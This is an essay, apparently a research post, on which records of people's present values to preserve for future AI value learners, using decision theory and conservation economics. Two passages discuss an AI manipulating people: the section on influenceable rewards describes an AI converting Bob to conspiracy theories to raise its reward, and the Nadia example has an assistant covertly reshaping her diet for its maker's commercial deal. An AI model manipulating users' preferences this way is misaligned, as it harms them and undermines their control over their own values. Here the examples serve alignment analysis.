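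Suppose her past self would have rated music 10 and physics 2, and her present self rates music 3 and physics 8. If these are the only two selves that count and her past self gets a quarter of the weight, music scores 4.75 and physics 6.5, so she should go to university. Music scores higher only if her past self gets more than about 38% of the weight.

A diary or an old interview could supply the past scores, which Blandine might now misremember. It could also help with the weights by showing what she gave up to practise, which would be relevant if she still benefits from those sacrifices. Pettigrew suggests in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) that people owe their past selves some consideration if those selves made sacrifices that put them where they are.

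No record can fix the weight exactly, though, and Pettigrew accepts that his view allows a wide range of weights. It is also unclear whether a 10 from Blandine at nineteen means the same as a 10 from her at thirty. Applying the idea to whole societies takes a further step, because people in 2076 will not be later selves of people in 2026. They might still owe something to a generation that had made sacrifices for them, but a generation that left them debts and a damaged climate would have a weaker claim.

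In everyday life, people rarely consult someone's former values. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether dementia is an exception, since it can cause people to lose their grip on things that used to matter to them. A value learner would likewise have reason to examine why a value disappeared. Old records seem most relevant when people have lost the ability to hold or express a value, and least relevant when they thought about it and changed their minds.

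### When the AI can change what people want

An AI that learns someone's values may also be able to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI would do if the reward function it tries to satisfy depended on the person's state of mind and the AI could alter that state.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now hates the idea and scores it at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further showing at +100. An AI that tries to satisfy Bob as he is at each moment will convert him if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero. Bob will be satisfied, but only because the AI replaced his original preferences.

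An AI that always obeys the preferences Bob had when it started will protect him if it started before he encountered the theories. If it started after he became a believer, it will keep him one, and if he happens to come to his senses, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Whether an old record of Bob's preferences protects him or traps him therefore depends on when it was made.

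Obeying someone's earlier wishes can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An AI that followed his ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for choosing which preferences an AI should serve. Each rule either allows the AI to influence people in ways that seem wrong or risks making it too cautious to be useful. The last column of the table is an inference about what an archive could add.

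| Whose preferences count | Main problem | What a record could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy | Evidence that this has happened |
| The person at the end | The AI has even more freedom to change people | Evidence that this has happened |
| The person at the start | Reward lock-in | The starting preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course | The starting point and the usual pace of change |
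| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | There may be almost nothing the AI can do | The starting point and the usual pace of change |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later | Very little |
| One privileged version of the person, such as their extrapolated volition | Somebody has to choose the version | Evidence about the chosen version |
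| Every version the person could become, each of which must prefer the AI's plan to inaction | Often only inaction passes | The views of some versions that existed |

### A baseline for detecting influence

Carroll and colleagues point out that influence on a person has to be judged against a baseline, and they use the way the person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. An old survey can be only part of that comparison, because people would have changed without the AI too.

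Suppose that support for some policy rises by one percentage point a year from 2006 to 2022, when it reaches 60%. By 2032 it is 90%, but the earlier trend would have taken it only to 70%, which leaves 20 points to explain. An investigator whose only earlier record was the 2022 survey would see a rise of 30 points and could not tell how much of it was ordinary change.

The 20-point difference is only a reason to investigate. A war, a scandal or a very good new argument could have caused it. Comparing people who used AI heavily with people who hardly used it would help, although the two groups probably differed to begin with, and heavy users may have influenced their friends in the other group.

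Even a perfect measurement of influence would not show whether that influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story behind an example, but not its mathematics, can make the same influence look desirable. If Bob's numbers described a man who dreads exercise until he has taken it up, many people would want the AI to encourage him.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of value, and argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. An AI that froze everyone's values would fail this standard, as would a manipulative one.

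Imagine Helen and Nadia both stop eating meat. Helen reads about farming, tries a month without meat, argues with her brother about it and decides not to go back. Nadia's assistant quietly drops meat from its recipe suggestions because its maker has a deal with a plant-based food company. After a year, she finds she no longer likes the taste of meat. Surveys from before and after would show the same change in both women, and an animal welfare campaigner might be equally pleased with either change.

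One plausible test of legitimacy is how far a person directed the change and could have stopped it. Helen's case passes easily. Nadia didn't know anything was happening, so she had no chance to object. To apply the test, a learner would need records of how the change happened, such as what the assistant suggested, what it disclosed, and what each woman said about the change at the time. These are different from records of what the women wanted for dinner.

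The test doesn't work everywhere. Small children have little control over their upbringing, yet few people would call all education manipulation. A record of a childhood could show what the parents taught and how, but people would still have to decide what parents may do.

A baseline from 2026 has a related weakness, because AI wasn't the first influence on people's values. Advertisers, governments and social media companies had been shaping them for decades. Anyone who thinks some of that influence was illegitimate has no reason to treat the values of 2026 as a clean starting point. If a learner compared Nadia's diet before and after a year of her assistant's recipes, the earlier diet would already reflect a lifetime of supermarket advertising.

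## Which records should be made first when nobody knows what will be needed?

Any baseline from 2026 will be imperfect, and nobody can record everything that might serve as one. People also have to choose what to record decades before anyone knows what a value learner will need. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether a government should open a forest to logging before knowing what the forest was worth.

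### Being able to decide later

A simple cost-benefit calculation picks the choice with the highest estimated average benefit. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974) independently showed that this method favours irreversible choices too often. Henry's example was a ring road through public forests around Paris. Sunstein (*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, 2008) retells Arrow and Fisher's example, in which a government can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging.

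The government can still cut the trees down if it later learns that they are worth little, but it can't put them back if it cuts them down and then learns that they were precious. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives an example in which a project costs 1 and will turn out to be worth either 2 or 0, with equal chances, so its expected profit is zero. If a planner can wait a year and learn the outcome before deciding, she pays only in the good case and makes a profit of 1 half the time. If she counts next year's money at 90% of this year's, waiting is worth 0.45. Economists call this gain from learning before deciding the *quasi-option value*. Waiting isn't always best. If the good outcome is worth 4, acting now has an expected profit of 1.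 Waiting is worth 1.35 at the same discount, but less than 1 if she counts next year's money at under two-thirds of this year's.

Waiting to record people is often the irreversible choice. Nobody in 2056 will be able to interview someone who is eighty in 2026, but if somebody records an interview in 2026, people in 2056 can use it, ignore it or delete it. Suppose the interview has a 10% chance of preventing a mistake, a benefit of 30 units, and a 90% chance of being out of date and doing 5 units of harm to anyone who relies on it. For a learner that relied on it regardless, its expected value would be 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5, or −1.5. If people can first find out whether it is out of date, they will use it only when it helps, and its expected value is 0.1 × 30, or 3.

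This gain depends on people in 2056 being able to tell when the interview is out of date. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, points out that keeping a choice open gains nothing if nothing will resolve the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that the original result assumes the information will arrive whatever the planner does. But making a few records is itself a way to learn. Fifty trial interviews would show whether people can explain their views on AI-signed consent forms at all, so it makes sense to try several kinds of record on a small scale before paying for a lot of one kind.

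Few researchers have measured quasi-option values. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that the possibility of learning more justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting to learn more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to take missing records seriously, but we still need to estimate how useful those records would be.

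### A rule of thumb

The following rule is only an illustration and doesn't come from the economists' papers. Record something now if

$$c<p(1-r)B$$

where *c* is the cost, *p* is the chance that a learner will need the record, *B* is what the record is worth if needed, and *r* is the share of that worth that a learner could reconstruct from other evidence.

Suppose *c* is 1, *p* is 0.1 and *B* is 30. If a learner could reconstruct 80% of the record, making it is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 30, or 0.6, which is less than it costs. If a learner could reconstruct only 20%, it is worth 2.4, and somebody should make it. The answer changes with *p*:

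| Chance that a learner needs the record | Worth if *r* = 0.8 | Worth if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The record that is hard to reconstruct is worth its cost if *p* is above about 4%, while the other is worth its cost only if *p* is above about 17%.

The rule already includes the value of being able to decide later, because it counts *B* only when the record is needed and treats the record as unused otherwise. Adding a bonus for irreversibility would count that value twice.

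Tests like Kim and Lee's give some idea of *r*, and an archivist can draw up a budget for *c*. But *p* and *B* are guesses, since nobody has yet built a value learner that searched for old records. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) shows how hard *B* can be to foresee. Botanists found a wild relative of corn on a Mexican mountainside that was due for development. Unlike farmed corn, it grows back every year, and Fisher and Krutilla estimated that a successful hybrid could save American farmers around $4 billion a year. They called the figure highly conjectural, and nobody could have made even a conjectural estimate before the plant was discovered.

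Guesses also make the rule easy to abuse. A *p* of one in ten thousand and a *B* of 30,000 give the same product as 0.1 and 30, so anyone can justify any record by imagining high enough stakes. The rule is more useful for comparing records, because a mistake about how likely people are to build value learners at all would change every candidate's score by the same proportion and leave their order the same.

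The cost of a record has to include its upkeep. In *Economics and Digital Preservation* (2011), Berman and Lavoie, who led an American task force on the subject, warn that one-time funding doesn't meet long-term needs. If making a record costs 1 and keeping it costs 0.03 a year, fifty years of storage bring the total to 2.5, so even the record worth 2.4 would cost slightly more than it's worth.

### A leak can't be undone either

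Sunstein points out that there may be irreversible losses on both sides of a decision. A country that gives up coal to limit climate change might build nuclear power stations, which carry lasting risks of their own. Likewise, an archivist can never make up for failing to interview someone who has died, but also can't recall an interview that thieves have copied. If *q* is the chance of a leak or misuse and *H* is the harm it would do, the rule becomes

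$$c+qH<p(1-r)B$$

If the record worth 2.4 has a 5% chance of leaking and a leak would do 20 units of harm, the risk adds 1 to the cost. The total cost is then 2, so the record is still worth making. If a leak would do 40 units of harm, the risk adds 2 and the total cost is 3, so the record is not worth making.

Neither loss deserves special treatment just because it is permanent. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible. The decision should depend on how bad each loss would be and how soon somebody has to choose. An archivist who expects much better privacy protection in five years could reasonably put off a sensitive interview with a healthy thirty-year-old, at the risk that her views will have changed by then. With a ninety-year-old, waiting may mean the interview never happens. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes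 a similar point about decisions in general, that delay can preserve options but can also mean missing the only chance to act.

### Ranking records on a fixed budget

An archive that can't afford every worthwhile record has to rank them. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, worked out a ranking for endangered species, which he treated as libraries that hold some books in common. Noah has limited room, and taking a species on board raises its chance of survival. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), a blog post, explains the formula:

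$$R=(D+U)\,\frac{\Delta P}{C}$$

Here *D* is the species' distinctiveness, *U* is its usefulness or appeal, Δ*P* is how much the ark improves its chance of survival, and *C* is the cost. Distinctiveness plays much the same role as 1 − *r*. An archive could similarly rank records by *p*(1 − *r*)*B*/*c* and work down the list until the money runs out.

Suppose one species has a 99% chance of survival and another has 1%, and the same money could raise either chance by one percentage point. In Weitzman's model, the money should go to the safer species. The genes the two share will probably survive in the safer species anyway, so helping the other protects little except its unique genes. For the same reason, rescuing a nearly hopeless archive is a poor use of money if a safe archive already holds most of its contents. The argument doesn't apply to the only recordings of a language, because no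 other archive holds anything like them.

Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, consider Weitzman's formula more suitable for gene banks and zoos than for wild habitats, where species depend on one another. They show that this dependence can reverse the order in which species should be protected. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, for example, protecting the prey can be the best way to keep both. Records also depend on one another. A survey's codebook is worthless alone, but without it thousands of answers could be unusable, so it belongs near the top of the list.

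Other records partly replace one another, as interviews and survey answers did in Park and colleagues' tests. Similarly, the first hundred interviews in a language with none will usually teach a learner more than another hundred interviews with Americans. An archive should therefore update its ranking as it collects records, rather than spend its whole budget on the kind that ranked first at the start.

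Some records can also wait longer than others. Suppose an archive can afford to make only one record a year, and each costs 1. Record A is worth 2.4 if made this year and 2.3 if made next year. Record B is worth 1.5 if made this year and nothing afterwards. If the archive makes A first, it gains 1.4 after costs and loses B. If it makes B first, it gains 0.5 this year and 1.3 next year, for a total of 1.8.

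### A much more capable AI

A future AI might work out nearly everything about present values from the messages, photographs, purchase records and medical files people already leave behind. A system far better than today's could find patterns in them that nobody now suspects. Then *r* in the rule would be close to 1. With *p* and *B* as before, a record is no longer worth making once *r* exceeds two-thirds.

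This is a good objection to paying for more ordinary polling, but a weaker one to recording reasons that people have never expressed. Someone unsure how strong the objection is can average over both possibilities. Suppose *r* will be 0.95 if AI turns out to be that good at reconstruction and 0.2 if it doesn't. At even odds, the record is worth about 1.3 and somebody should make it. For someone 70% confident in the AI, it is worth only about 0.8. The record stops being worth making at about 62% confidence.

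Better AI could also make records more useful. A capable learner might learn more from an interview than its interviewer did, just as chemists found new reactions in old measurements. AI interviewers are already making long interviews cheaper, which lowers *c*.

If a value learner arrives as early as 2030, about 97% of the people alive in 2026 will still be living, so it will be able to interview most of them itself. A shorter wait makes death a weaker reason to hurry, but the main reasons to make records early would still be that some people will die before the system arrives and that others will change their views.

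### What living people can answer

A learner that serves only living people's present wishes can ask them, so *p* is close to zero for an old record. But living people are less able to say how their grandparents would have answered, or whether an AI changed their own minds. The more often a learner faces such questions about the past, the less this objection weakens the case for records.

Suppose living people could meet 70% of the needs that an old record would otherwise serve. Then *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.03, and the record's value falls from 2.4 to 0.72. It is then worth making at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 1, so someone who finds the objection fairly convincing can still support cheap records. A good compromise is to record a short first interview and ask permission to call back, so that the same person can later answer follow-up questions with her earlier words in front of her.

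### Better uses for the money

The rule accounts for other uses of the money only if *c* stands for the good the money would otherwise have done. Ford Foundation's *For the American Voices Project to conduct a qualitative census of poverty* (2019) lists a $2 million grant for interviews with American households. Charity evaluators estimate that mosquito nets save a life for roughly every $5,000 spent, so the same money could save about 400 people. Those people will certainly need the nets, but nobody knows whether a value learner will need the interviews.

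The better of two replies is that interviews like these have other uses. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *A Public Platform for Open Mixed-Methods Research*, about 250 researchers have already used them. If a study of poverty is worth its cost to people now, its value to a future learner has to justify only the extra expense of keeping it usable. The other reply is that a value learner might affect billions of people, so even a small improvement would be worth more than 400 lives. That could be true, but it depends on multiplying a guess at a very small number by a guess at a very large one.

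A donor who could give to any cause probably shouldn't start with a large interview programme meant only for value learners. The case against adding a question to a survey that is already going ahead is much weaker, because dropping the question would free very little money for anything else.

### Choosing what to record, and performing for the record

Whoever chooses the questions can influence what a learner later concludes. If archivists asked people only whether AI should be safe, and never who should control it, safety would look like the public's main concern. Berman and Lavoie distinguish the people who select material from those who own it, preserve it, pay for it and benefit from it. They expect preservation to be more sustainable when these groups' interests are aligned. Letting one organisation do everything would be the simplest way to align them, but it would also give that organisation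 the most control over the record.

Archivists can limit this control without giving it up entirely. They can choose respondents by lottery, let communities add their own questions, and record which questions they rejected and why. They can also start interviews with open questions. Interviewers for the American Voices Project began by asking people to "tell me the story of your life", according to the project's *A novel qualitative data platform*. Open questions let people bring up what they care about most, such as a dying village or a brother in prison, even if the organisers never thought to ask about it.

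People may also exaggerate their answers to influence a future AI. If Marcus thinks a powerful AI will one day add up the answers, he has a reason to rate the hospital's proposal 0 when he thinks it deserves a 2. A campaign group could tell its members what to say. A random sample would keep campaigners from volunteering in large numbers, but not from exaggerating once chosen. Exaggeration reduces *B* in the rule, and could make it negative if a learner took the answers at face value.

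People would be less likely to perform if they didn't know the purpose of the interview, but then they couldn't consent to it. An interviewer could instead get permission for ordinary research at the start and ask permission for use by future AI systems at the end, when the answers already exist and the person can still refuse. If the interviewer told a random half of the participants about the AI use at the start, comparing the two groups' answers would show how much people perform. It would also help if the archive did not promise participants that their answers would count as votes.

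### Comparing the candidates

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence about reconstruction, learning targets and privacy. The table leaves out *B* because there is little basis for saying which of these records would be worth more if a learner needed them.

| Candidate | Cost (*c*) | Share a learner could reconstruct (*r*) | Chance of need (*p*) | Harm from a leak (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
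| Reasons behind survey answers | Low if the survey is already running | Low | High | Moderate |
| Dated collections of text | Low | Low if every copy is lost | High | Low for published text |
| Transcripts of small-group deliberation | Low if someone has already paid for the meeting | Very low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Under-recorded languages and communities | High per person | Very low | Moderate | High, and shared by the whole group |
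| Repeated long interviews with the same people | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies' conversation logs | Low to store, high to protect | Low | Moderate | Very high |

Adding questions about people's reasons to existing surveys looks like the best bargain. NSF plans to spend $14–16 million on two rounds of the General Social Survey, or roughly $1,900 for each of the 4,000 or so people interviewed in a round. Interviews average 90 minutes, so a minute costs about $20. Taking two more minutes to ask why someone gave a particular answer would cost about $40 per person, or $160,000 per round. The true figure is probably lower, because the $20 includes the cost of finding people and arranging interviews, which extra questions wouldn't increase. A few such questions, on subjects where people with the same answer are likely to have different reasons, would be a sensible start.

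Much of the work of preserving dated text is keeping existing copies and publishing their hashes, which costs almost nothing per document. An archive can delay this work while several safe copies exist, but it is urgent for a collection with one copy and one funder.

France's climate convention cost over €5 million for 150 members, or more than €33,000 each, so transcribing the small-group discussions of members who consented would have added little to the total. Organising new assemblies only to produce transcripts would be hard to justify, because the transcripts would be of little use under several theories of value learning.

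Work with under-recorded communities costs more because it needs interviewers who speak the language and have earned people's trust. It should still start early, with the oldest speakers, because these records are the most likely to be lost if the work is delayed. The rule may also undervalue them. Sunstein argues that people who mourn the loss of a species mean that something unique is gone, and don't see it as interchangeable with money. Many people feel the same way about a language. A community might want recordings for its grandchildren even if no AI ever learns from them, and in that case the community should decide what they contain.

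Long interviews are the most expensive candidate tried on a national scale. The American Voices Project held more than 2,700 of them between 2019 and 2022, each followed by a survey. The Ford Foundation's grant alone comes to about $740 per interview. *Listening to the Voices of America* argues for making the project permanent, partly because the interviews reach small or hidden populations and reveal "submerged values and attitudes".

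Its participants would be good candidates for the first repeat interviews. Nearly all of them told their stories before ChatGPT existed, and nobody could collect such first interviews now. Interviewing 500 of them again would cost at least $370,000 at the same rate. Interviewers could ask what has changed in their lives and views, and whether they have talked to an AI about any of it. Some will have moved or will refuse, and a few more will die each year the project is delayed.

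Conversation logs should come last, even though they are cheap to store and full of people's reasons. They contain things people told a chatbot because they didn't want anyone else to know, and a leak could expose millions of them at once. With *q* at 1%, an *H* of 300 would cancel out the value of a record worth 3, even if storage were free. Conversations that people reread and choose to donate are an exception.
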